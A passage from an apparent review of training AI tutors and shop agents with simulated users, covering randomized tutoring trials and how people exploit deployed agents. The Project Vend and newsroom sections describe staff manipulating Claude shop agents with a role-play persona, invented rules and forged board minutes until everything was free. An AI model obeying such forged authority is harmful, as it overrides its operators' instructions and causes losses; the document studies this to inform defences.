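The tutor trained with StudentSim was rated highest on all three measures, but the simulated student may not account for most of its lead. Only that tutor's reward included the two extra scores, which directly target accuracy and teaching style, where its lead was largest. On teaching quality, which neither score measures directly, it led the GPT-5.4 version by only 0.23 points. Yang and colleagues reply that the extra scores are computed from StudentSim's internal representations, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical advantage, but training a tutor with StudentSim and without the extra scores would show how much the simulated student itself contributes. The raters judged the written advice, and the study didn't measure whether anyone played better chess after reading it.

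### Does the student respond to teaching as a real one would?

For training a tutor, the property that matters most is what Adak and colleagues call interventional fidelity. A simulated student has it if different teaching changes the student in the way it would change a real one. Suppose a tutor can either tell a student the answer or give a hint, and the outcome is whether the student later solves a new problem alone. With S for the simulated success rate and H for the real one, the simulator should satisfy

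S(hint) − S(tell) ≈ H(hint) − H(tell)

The two differences should at least have the same sign. An error common to both options cancels out, as it does when ranking agents. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Students | Solve the new problem after being told | Solve it after a hint | Advantage of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Simulator A | 46% | 44% | −2 points |
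| Simulator B | 70% | 80% | +10 points |

Real students need hints, and a tutor learns to give them when trained with Simulator B, even though that simulator misses the real rates by 30 points. A tutor trained with Simulator A, which is within six points of those rates, learns to tell students the answer instead.

Recorded conversations can't show how a student would have replied to a different tutor message, because each contains only one tutor message at any point. The comparison by Scarlatos and colleagues therefore checks only how a simulated student replies to the message the tutor sent. Comparing different students in the records doesn't solve this. If tutors give the answer mainly to students who are badly stuck, giving the answer will look less effective than it is.

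A proper test would randomly assign real students at the same point in a problem to get one of two messages, then give them a new problem without help. The simulated students would start from the same conversations and get both messages. Detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 50% on the new problem would take about 385 real students per message. A large platform could run this test, but it would check only one of the several teaching choices a tutor makes in every conversation.

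### How few studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of language-model tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Twelve studies showed only that a component or a response worked, and 49 showed only that the teaching looked good. Another 17 showed an effect on a task or on the interaction, and the review puts both of the tutoring rewards described above in this group. Only 10 measured learning in people, and only one of those measured transfer to new material or delayed retention. The reviewers point out that these proportions aren't failure rates, since many of the studies weren't designed to show that anyone learned.

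In the review's study-by-study table, 14 of the 88 studies used or tested simulated students, and none of those measured human learning. Fifteen studies trained a model specifically for tutoring, but only one of them measured human learning, and its system learned which exercise to set next. The other nine studies that measured human learning tested tutors without such training, so they can show whether a language model can teach, but not whether practice with simulated students improves its teaching.

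## Randomized trials of AI tutors with real students

A tutoring reward should predict what students can do alone after the lesson. To check whether it does, researchers need real students, a fair comparison and a test that students take without the tutor. Several recent trials roughly meet these conditions. They also show how often real students ignore the tutor, which conversations with a simulated student can't show.

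### Random assignment and unaided tests

Let Y_i(π) be the score student i would get on a later test after lessons from a tutor with policy π. For tutoring, H(π) is the average of these scores over all the students the developer wants to teach. Researchers can't observe both H(π) and H(μ) in the same students, because a student who has learned fractions from one tutor can't learn them afresh from another. But if they assign students to tutors at random, each group is a fair sample of all the students, and the difference between the groups' average scores estimates H(π) − H(μ). If students choose their tutor, the more motivated ones may pick one tutor more often, and they would probably score higher with either.

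Students have to be tested without help, because a student who has just talked to a tutor may be repeating what it wrote. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) shows how much this matters. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools used the maths platform Eedi. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Some students, chosen at random, always got a written hint. The others got a tutor, and the platform chose at random for each session whether it was a human or LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. A human tutor checked LearnLM's messages before they were sent. The student then tried the same question again and later moved on to the next topic.

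| Help after the mistake | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second attempt is similar to what Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward, since their simulated student retries the same problem after the lesson. Human tutors beat hints by about 26 points on the second attempt, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Both measures rank the three kinds of help in the same order, but someone who saw only the second attempts would greatly overestimate how much tutoring improved later work. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

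### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a larger trial with 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly picked about half the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode in Google's Gemini app, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes kept their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same training.

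Teachers set the objectives for the Gemini lessons, wrote the opening prompts, introduced the topic and led a discussion at the end. In between, students worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes and helped think through questions. Over eight weeks, 69.0% of the students in these classes reached the planned 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours.

In June, Ghahramani (2026) announced the trial's results for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. An outside firm wrote and gave the maths tests. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher than the other students, after adjustment for starting scores. An effect in SD is the difference between group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect of this size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about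 the 60th.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. It is wide for 1,763 students because the trial randomised 48 whole classes, and students who share a teacher tend to do well or badly together. The benefit was about 0.2 SD larger for each SD that a student was ahead at the start. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 classes finished 0.08 SD behind their comparison classes.

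The tutor would have received a high reward for the quality of its conversations. A smaller Gemini model that classified the transcripts found guiding questions in 76.4% of the tutor's messages and direct solutions in only 2.1%. The share of conversations in which students mainly sought the answer fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in late November. The published figures combine both grades, so grade 7 may have had worse conversations. Because students shared devices, the researchers couldn't match transcripts to test scores, so they couldn't tell which kinds of conversation led to learning.

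The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the devices, the work in pairs and the new lesson format, because the comparison classes had none of these. This matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the tutor's messages were any good than to a school that wants to adopt the whole package.

### A tutor that students seldom used

Students in Tennessee had access to an AI tutor for two years but mostly did not use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students in 18 middle schools who were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions practising on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which offers hints and questions but not answers. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included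 other practice software.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others on the district's maths test. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. That is about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor found 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classes that used it most efficiently, so there is no sign that Khanmigo added anything.

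This may be because most students did not use Khanmigo often. For 563 students in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the student was doing. Although 96% of them used it at some point, the median student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
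|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject | 9.3% |

Few students explained their thinking or asked about something they didn't understand. One asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Another told the tutor to just give the answer, saying the exercise was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it. A bare answer isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a question like "What is 6 × 8?" calls for one.

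In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, instead emphasises the estimated effect of a full year's participation, which was 0.14 SD in the second year. This estimate adjusts for the many students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, which is reasonable. But "participation" means attending those sessions, not talking to Khanmigo, so the figure measures the effect of the whole programme and provides little evidence about the tutor.

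In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Use was also low in another AI tutoring programme. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of that programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

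### Trials at universities

Three university trials found that students learned more with AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed the tools for their own courses. Some built tutors that questioned students about their reasoning, while others built exam practice or role-plays with simulated business partners. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, then compared how exam results had changed from earlier years. On exams without AI, usually supervised and on paper, the tools raised scores by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally and 0.32 SD when each student did.

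Li and colleagues contrast this gain with earlier studies in which students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools, and they credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That may be right, but their comparison classes had no experimental tool, so the trial doesn't show that an instructor's tool beats a standard one. Researchers have also obtained good results with tutors they designed themselves. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they studied a textbook for an exam with prizes or payment at stake. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own, so a reward that always penalises early help could train a tutor to withhold useful help.

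Kestin and colleagues' physics experiment at Harvard, published in 2025, had the most favourable result. Students had one lesson in a well-run active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, and the researchers randomised which lesson was taught which way. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. The comparison was demanding, since active-learning classes usually work better than lectures. But the tutor taught the whole lesson, so students could hardly ignore it, and the test didn't measure what they remembered at the end of the course.

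### Learning which problem to set next

The only trained system in Adak and colleagues' review with evidence of human learning chose exercises for students. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei for *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Every student had the same lessons and chatbot, which held back answers until the student had made an effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, and half to a sequence that adapted to each student.

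The adaptive system describes a student's mastery of a topic with three numbers, which are a starting level, a ceiling, and a learning speed. It can't observe these numbers, so it tracks many possible combinations of them. After each problem, it gives more weight to the combinations that fit what the student did, including how many serious attempts they made and how well they used the chatbot (a language model estimates both). It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence that should raise performance most.

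At the end of the course, 770 students took a written exam with no digital devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The two groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain, but the researchers didn't assign effort at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

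This is a success for planning with a simulated student, but that student is very different from the ones that dialogue tutors talk to. It writes nothing and only predicts how a number will rise after an easy or a hard problem. Its settings were calibrated on an earlier pilot with real students, and the real student's next attempt corrects its estimates. The system can choose only among four levels of difficulty, and every student had to solve at least two problems at each of the three harder levels, so the system has few ways to exploit any errors in the model. A dialogue tutor can write almost anything, which gives it more ways to exploit a simulated student's errors, and if it trains entirely in simulation, no data from real students corrects them.

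The trial's result therefore supports using reinforcement learning to choose problems. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether training the chatbot's messages on a simulated student would have helped.

### Structure, supervision and use

| Trial | Comparison group | What led students to use the tutor | Recorded use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Usual lessons | Teachers built lessons around it | 69% reached 12 hours | +0.26 SD |
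| UK schools, 2 months | Human tutors | The platform opened a chat after a mistake | One chat per mistake on a unit's first question | +5.5 points, interval includes zero |
| Tennessee, 2 years | Usual remedial teaching | Students could open it during practice | 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake | +0.06 SD a year |
| Taipei, 5 months | Same chatbot, fixed problem order | Students could ask it about required homework | Better-quality chats with adaptive order | +0.15 SD |
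| 19 universities, a term or more | Classes due to start a term later | Depended on the instructor | Uneven | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Harvard, two lessons | Active-learning class | The tutor gave the lesson | Whole lesson | About twice the gain |

The trial that relied on struggling students to start the conversation had the weakest result. Oreopoulos and Low similarly note that in earlier trials, the conversation was already under way when the comparison began. In the UK trial, for example, the platform opened the chat and, by their account, presented every tutor as human. Students may feel freer to ignore a program than a person who is waiting for a reply.

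But the table doesn't prove that use explains the results, because the trials differ in too many other ways. The students ranged from 12-year-olds to undergraduates, and some tests covered a single lesson, others a whole year of maths. In Tennessee, many of the comparison students also had practice software, which left less room for improvement than in Sierra Leone.

Getting students to use a tutor more may not be enough, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2026 study by Robinson and colleagues, who assigned human tutors to encourage children to use a reading platform. The children used it more but didn't read any better. In a single class in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues ran another experiment that varied whether students had to consult an AI tutor after a mistake. The tutor's help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the gains on a short test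 a week later were small and uncertain.

### Why a simulated student can't show non-use

A simulated student always replies, so a simulated score assumes that students use the tutor whenever it could help. Let u(π) be the share of those occasions on which real students do use it, and g(π) the average gain when they do. If the tutor changes nothing on the other occasions, its overall benefit is

u(π) · g(π)

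Even a perfect simulation of the conversation would measure only g(π). Suppose, with invented numbers, that tutor A adds 10 points when students use it but they use it only 15% of the time, while tutor B adds 6 points and students use it 40% of the time. The overall benefit is 1.5 points for A and 2.4 for B, but a developer who tested both in simulation would choose A.

Training can make this worse, because how a tutor teaches affects whether students come back. In the UK trial, the human tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often because of pace (44.3% of changes). LearnLM kept asking thoughtful questions after the student had lost patience, and one tutor described children who had already found the answer asking, "Can I go now?" The tutors could step in before the student gave up. A simulated student instructed to collaborate would have kept answering, and a judge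 might well have praised the tutor for its questions.

Penalizing a tutor for giving away the answer carries the same risk. The penalty makes sense if the student stays, but some students who want the answer will close the window when they don't get it. The Tennessee trial can't show how often this happened because all the students had the same version of Khanmigo. Finding out would require a second version with different rules about answers.

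A developer could let the simulated student stay silent or leave, just as a simulated bargainer can walk away. The Tennessee records cover 56,362 exercise sessions with a mistake and would give a realistic starting rate for how often students do this. However, they only show how students responded to Khanmigo, and the developer needs to know how students would respond to a tutor that doesn't exist yet. If the simulated student leaves 83% of the time whatever the tutor does, every policy loses the same proportion of its score and the ranking stays the same. The simulator has to predict which messages make students leave, which requires data from real students who have used several different tutors.

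### Do simulated scores agree with the trials?

So far, there are almost no AI tutors whose scores with simulated and real students can be compared. LearnLM comes closest. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used it as a baseline when they tested their own tutor on a simulated student, and the UK trial also used it. But human tutors edited its messages in the trial, and the two studies may have used different versions. More importantly, data on one tutor isn't enough to tell whether the two scores rank tutors in the same order. The trial compared LearnLM with human tutors and hints, but neither has been scored with that simulated student.

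Chung and colleagues also ran simulations, which supported using information from students' chats and code edits to choose problems. The trial didn't test that claim, because no group had an adaptive sequence that was chosen without this information.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the best trial for comparing tutors. The researchers paid adults $50 a session to prepare for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Participants took a 27-question test, were randomly assigned to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test unaided, with new questions. The analysis covers 2,383 people. On average, those with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by 0.6 points less than those with a human tutor, a difference small enough to be chance.

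The study shows how well ratings of teaching predict learning, though it has no simulated students. Experienced GRE tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and a program checked the conversations for six teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain. Some poorly rated AI tutors still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutors. This is a reason for caution about rewards that rely on judges, although the gains for individual tutors are rather uncertain.

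Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helped the tutors with poor ratings. Typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, and students wrote more to the faster tutors. In the maths section, students who wrote more also solved more practice problems, and those who solved more improved more. These are correlations, but they point to another gap in simulated scores, because a slow reply doesn't affect a simulated student.

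However, the trial can't measure non-use, because the researchers excluded AI sessions in which the student sent fewer than three messages or hardly tried the practice problems. This removed 186 sessions, about 8% of those that would otherwise have counted, even though participants were paid to study for an hour.

Adding the missing simulated scores would take little work because the prompts, code and data are public. Someone could have the same tutors teach simulated students the same material and check whether the simulated gains rank the tutors in the same order as the real gains. This would be a useful first test of ranking transfer, but it wouldn't test training transfer, because nobody trained these tutors on those simulated students.

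### A trial with several tutors

To test a tutoring reward directly, researchers could randomly assign students to tutors that differ widely in their simulated scores. The tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained would be good candidates, because they all started from the same model and their simulated scores lead to a bold prediction. The simulated student improved most with the tutor trained without a penalty for giving away answers. That tutor should also teach real students the most if the solve rate is a good measure of learning, but it may well teach them the least if they just copy its answers.

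The researchers should publish the simulated scores before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the results. They should randomise individual students within each class, which keeps the teacher and lessons the same across groups and gives a much more precise estimate than randomising whole classes. One group should get the practice problems but no tutor. *StudentBench* had no such group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from practice alone. At the end, every student should take an unaided test on new problems, and the analysis should include everyone, even those who never wrote to their tutor.

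Such a trial would have to be large. In *StudentBench*, individual gains had an SD of about 16 points, and each AI tutor had roughly 160 sessions. The difference between two tutors therefore has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, more than half the average benefit of having an AI tutor. Reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 470 students per tutor.

Checking a whole ranking is harder still. Suppose the tutors' true effects have an SD of 1 point. With 160 students per tutor, even a simulated score that predicted those effects perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured effects, because the measurements are noisy. With 500 students per tutor, the correlation would be about 0.8. Having few tutors also makes the correlation uncertain. A measured correlation of 0.7 across eight tutors is compatible with a true value anywhere from about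 0 to 0.94, while across 20 tutors the range is 0.37 to 0.87. Testing 20 tutors with 500 students each would take 10,000 students, which is realistic only for a large learning platform. A trial of three or four tutors with very different simulated scores would be a sensible start.

The researchers could also randomly require half of the students to consult their tutor after each mistake, and leave the choice to the others. Comparing only the students who chose to use each tutor would be misleading, since different tutors may attract different students. The required group gives a fair estimate of how well each tutor teaches when students use it, and the other group shows what happens when they are free to ignore it. If the simulated ranking is right for the required group but wrong for the other, the developer should work on predicting when students stop using the tutor. If it is wrong for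 both, the simulated student probably doesn't learn the way real students do.

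## How people adapt to deployed agents and exploit them

A simulator can match people closely when an agent launches and be badly wrong six months later. A simulated customer behaves the same way until a developer changes it, but real customers come back, remember what worked and tell their friends. The agent's score with people, H(π), can therefore change even if its policy π doesn't.

### A discount that customers learn to ask for

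Suppose a shop's agent gives 20% off to anyone who mentions a lower price at a rival shop. In simulation, 10% of customers mention one, so the average discount is 2%. If word spreads and 70% of real customers learn to do it, the average discount is 14%. If the shop's profit before discounts is 10% of list prices, it would make 8% in the simulation but lose 4% with real customers.

The discount changed customers' behavior by giving them a reason to mention a rival. The simulator's estimate that only 10% would mention one without such a reason may have been correct, and the agent did not exploit the simulator. A test with real people on launch day would have given the same 2%.

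Hardt and colleagues gave this kind of problem a formal model in *Strategic Classification* (2015). One player, the Jury, publishes a rule that sorts people into two groups. The other, the Contestant, knows the rule and can alter how they appear, at some cost. The Jury wants the rule to sort people correctly after they have made those alterations, so it tries to minimise

P(h(x) ≠ f(Δ(x)))

Here x is a person's actual situation, h(x) is the correct decision, f is the published rule, and Δ(x) is what the person presents once they know f. In the shop, h picks out the customers who really have a cheaper offer, while f gives the discount to anyone who claims to have one. The discount is worth $12 on a $60 order and typing the claim takes a few seconds, so almost anyone who knows the rule gains by bluffing. A rule that required a link to the rival's page and checked it would be harder to exploit.

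Customers usually don't see the agent's rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) covers the case where people have to estimate the rule from available data. Customers could use screenshots of other people's successful chats as that data.

### When retraining settles down

The shop could retrain its agent every month on the latest conversations. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a model's use changes the data for the next round of training. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears while a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ be the loss that training minimises. Retraining then gives

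θ_next = argmin over θ′ of the average of ℓ(z; θ′), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Retraining is certain to converge to a stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data and the model. Roughly, people mustn't react too strongly to small changes. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, this approach assumes that people's responses are smooth, whereas strategic classification starts from what they want.

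The shop shows how the condition works. Suppose 10% of customers really have a cheaper offer, and a further 3% bluff for every percentage point of discount. At 20% off, 60% bluff and 70% ask. The shop would like to give honest customers 20% and bluffers nothing, but it can't tell them apart. Each month it therefore picks the one discount with the smallest average squared error over last month's claims, which is 20% times the honest share of the claims. If the current discount is d percent, the next one is

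200 / (10 + 3d)

Starting from 20%, the discount goes to 2.9%, 10.8%, 4.7%, 8.3% and 5.7%, and settles at 6.7%. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the current discount moves the next one by less than a point. Near 6.7%, a one-point change moves the next discount by two thirds of a point.

Now suppose that 60% of customers bluff whenever the discount is at least 5%, and none do below that. The discount goes from 20% to 2.9%, which stops the bluffing. The next month's data then justify 20% again, so the discount alternates between the two values forever.

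A stable outcome can still be a poor one. At a 6.7% discount, 30% of customers ask, so the average discount is back to 2%, but honest customers get only a third of what the shop meant to give them. The condition also doesn't cover language models directly, because their loss isn't convex in their weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows more generally that any online learning method converges to stability if its average loss catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

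### An AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office

*Project Vend* is the best-documented case of people trying to influence a deployed agent over time. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with staff on Slack.

Staff talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and many others then used these to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When one employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it went back to offering them within days. Its steepest loss came from a large order of metal cubes, which it priced below cost because it hadn't looked up what they were worth, rather than because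 it haggled badly.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used newer models and showed the agent, Claudius, what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting, which was among the most useful changes. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

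Meanwhile, the customers' behavior had changed too. Anthropic reports that staff were tiring of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. The fixes therefore may not explain the whole fall in discounts, and there was no unmodified shop to compare with.

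### The newsroom trial

Later in 2025, Anthropic lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes an agent that followed its rules while a few colleagues used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

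After a week the newer version took over, with Seymour in charge. For a while it refused price cuts and special requests. Long then presented a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting that had suspended Seymour's authority to approve things. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the agent might have lost track of its instructions as its history filled up.

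A simulator that plays one customer at a time would miss much of this. Long learned from the first version and prepared a better approach for the second, and each success changed the price for everyone in the newsroom. Averaging results over separate conversations can't capture that kind of loss.

However, these customers were unusually keen to cause trouble. Anthropic wanted them to find weaknesses, and they had no reason to care if the shop failed. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude, and no one had trained it to run a shop or to deal with simulated hagglers. The trials are therefore good evidence that people adapt to an agent, but they aren't examples of simulated training that failed to transfer.

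### Deployed agents in 2026

Reports from 2026 add little about how people bargain with deployed agents. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna sets the prices at Andon Market, a shop open to the public. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's description of the shop as having no customers, so there was probably little haggling to study. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents struck 186 deals over the belongings of 69 employees, but both sides of every negotiation were Claude models.

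In November, Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* (2026) described a Chinese online shop that asked customers to stop using Alibaba's assistant to haggle repeatedly. One buyer claimed that Qwen had got a 210-yuan pan down to 180 with compliments and wishes for the seller's prosperity. The shop complained about the burden on its service team, and nobody has confirmed the prices. Still, if software does the asking, the customer can persist with almost no effort. In the terms of strategic classification, Δ(x) now takes very little effort, and a simulator built from people who typed their own requests will have far too few persistent customers.

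### Experiments with repeated play

There seems to be no controlled study in which the same people repeatedly return to bargain in free conversation with an unchanging language model. Fu and colleagues had people play ten rounds against GPT-5.4, but each round allowed at most three offers.

One-off negotiations show how much people could learn about exploiting an agent. In *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) had 41 people at a public event try to buy a used car from GPT-3.5. Both sides were given a price range of $10,000 to $50,000 for similar cars. The average price was about $21,700, but a quarter of participants failed to get below $30,000, while about a tenth paid less than $10,000. One buyer typed only the numbers 9000, 20000 and 15000, and the model lowered its price from $45,000 to $40,000, $35,000 and then $30,000. It made the last cut after the buyer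 had lowered their offer. Another buyer got a second discount by pasting in the same complaint about a missing airbag again.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and recent ones are better at arithmetic and harder to confuse. The spread in prices is more interesting, because everyone who paid $30,000 could have copied those who paid $9,000. Passers-by could watch the screen, so some participants may have copied others, but Schneider and colleagues didn't measure this.

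Economists have much better data on repeated interaction, though mostly with simple programs. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players. People often learned to exploit the programs, even when they knew little about them beforehand and the programs responded to what they did. Some studies ran for 100 rounds or more. Only a few of the 90 experiments involved bargaining, and those differed too much to support a common conclusion.

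In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people choose output in a two-firm market against programs that kept learning. People exploited every type of program except one that copied whichever firm earned more. To see why, suppose the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If both produce 4, each earns 16. If a person keeps producing 6, a program that always chooses its most profitable response cuts its output to 3, so the person earns 18 and the program 9. The imitating program instead raises its output to 6, so the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything.

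Duersch and colleagues call this strategic teaching, and they found it often. Customers could do the same to an agent that learns from them. If enough shoppers refuse every first offer for a month, the retrained agent will start with a lower price.

People don't always beat algorithms. March notes that sophisticated trading programs have outperformed people in some markets. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), which paired 58 people with each other and with algorithms, concluded that human superiority in such games could no longer be assumed.

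Strength in ordinary play gives an agent little protection against people who know its weakness. Even in Go, self-play doesn't guarantee that a program is hard to exploit if training hasn't reached an equilibrium. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

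### Students who want the answer

Students exploit tutoring agents by getting them to do the exercise. In the Tennessee trial, such requests were among the 12.6% of messages classed as low effort. That share probably understates how often students wanted the tutor to do the work, since those who expected a refusal could choose not to write.

In Sierra Leone, students often asked for answers in the first week but had almost stopped by late November, perhaps because they found that asking didn't work or because their teachers put a stop to it. By then, a simulated student based on the first week would have asked for answers far more often than real students did, so adaptation can also make a simulator too pessimistic.

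A low leak rate also offers less protection against a student who keeps trying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' most heavily penalized tutor leaked the solution in 5.4% of conversations. If a real student met the same rate and each attempt were independent, ten conversations about one problem would produce the solution at least once with probability 1 − 0.946¹⁰, or about 43%. A student who pressed harder might need fewer conversations.

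### Retraining, tougher simulators and hard limits

An agent must be retrained on fresh human data to recognize a new trick, but the retraining always comes after people have started using it. Data from the first month come from customers who haven't yet figured out how the agent behaves. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions of the theory in which people's responses build up over time, and retraining still converges if those responses are mild enough. The response to a viral post about a discount trick would not be mild. If more shoppers let an assistant write for them, the fresh data may also include generated text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeated training on such text can make a model degenerate.

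Developers could instead train the agent against many simulated customers who bluff, nag and forge documents. This should find the simple tricks before customers do, and it is how researchers found the Go weakness. But Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had tried three ways to defend Go programs, including repeated training against attackers, and new attackers still beat every defended program. A conversation offers more possible moves than a Go board. Training against too many bluffers also makes the agent doubt honest customers. In the shop example, an agent that expects 60 of every 70 claims to be false offers 2.9%, and a customer with a real offer from a rival will probably accept the rival's offer.

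Hard limits are cruder but don't require predicting what people will do. If the software refuses any discount above 5%, the average discount can't exceed 5%, whether 10% or 100% of customers know the trick, and the shop with a 10% margin stays profitable. The limit also has to cover refunds, credits and free gifts, or the shop will lose money through those instead, as it did under Seymour. It has to be in ordinary software that no conversation can change, because Seymour was supposed to be a limit and someone used forged minutes to remove it.

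Limiting discounts to 5% loses the sales that a larger discount would have won. Customers will also learn the limit, and then 5% off becomes the normal price. That seems a reasonable trade for a shop, which can at least calculate its worst case before launch. Fixed limits work less well for tutoring. A program can block a tutor from ever stating the solution, but a student who learns this can paste the question into another chatbot.

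## Outcomes at the end of a conversation and effects weeks or months later

An outcome reward comes at the end of a conversation, but much of what developers care about happens later. They want a student to still be able to divide fractions next month, or a customer to come back to the shop. Developers can't wait months for the result of every training conversation, so they use the outcome at its end as a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later, more important outcome. An agent can score better on the surrogate while making the later outcome worse, even if all its counterparts are real people.

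### When an early measure can replace a later one

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a cancer drug by the size of the tumour before they know how long patients will live. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for doing this safely. Let W be the agent a person talked to, S the early measure, Y the later outcome, and X what was known about the person beforehand. The condition is

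P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Under this condition, if we already know a person's S and X, knowing which agent they talked to doesn't help predict Y. According to *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020), the condition holds in a randomised trial if the treatment affects Y only through S and no unmeasured factor influences both S and Y.

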